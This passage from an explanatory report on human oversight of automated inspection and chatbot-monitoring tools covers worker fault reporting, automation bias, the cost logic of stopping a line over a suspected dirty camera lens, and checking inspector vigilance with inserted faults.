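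Monitoring is more intrusive when the machine is a chatbot. A tool that warns staff about bad advice has to read every conversation, and *AI Watchdog* cites a survey in which 82% of users considered their chatbot conversations sensitive. The paper recommends running such a tool on the user's device, partly because the tool's records could show who is easiest to manipulate.

### Reports from workers and the right to stop the machine

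Inspectors may learn about a machine's faults before anyone else. For example, an inspector may notice that the camera keeps missing cracks near one edge, but only the maker may be able to fix the problem. The semiconductor workers described earlier thought they could have warned managers about problems with the robots if someone had asked.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. If managers receive a report that several inspectors have misread the same lamp, they therefore have reason to ask the maker to change the lamp rather than just provide more training.

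Workers need to act on some faults before they get a reply. Suppose the inspector suspects that the lens is dirty, which would cut the camera's detection rate from 99% to 70%. If 5,000 brackets pass in a shift and one in 1,000 is cracked, the camera would miss about 1.45 more cracked brackets per shift with a dirty lens. At 2,000 euros each, these would cost 2,900 euros if the inspector missed them too. If stopping the line to clean the lens costs 300 euros, it is worth doing when the chance of a dirty lens is above about 10%.

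An inspector who follows this rule will often stop the line and find a clean lens. If managers treat these stops as mistakes, they will discourage the useful ones too. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stop them, but workers who lose a bonus when output falls will be reluctant to use that power.

Workers will probably also stop reporting faults if nothing happens afterwards. A company can reduce that risk by telling each person who reports a fault what it decided and why, and by recording how long repairs take. A fall in reports could mean that the camera has improved or that inspectors have given up. Deliberately inserted faults help to show which. If inspectors still catch 80% of them but report fewer camera errors, the camera has probably improved. If they catch only 50%, they have probably stopped looking. When the maker says it has fixed a fault,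 the factory can retest the camera on the brackets it missed.
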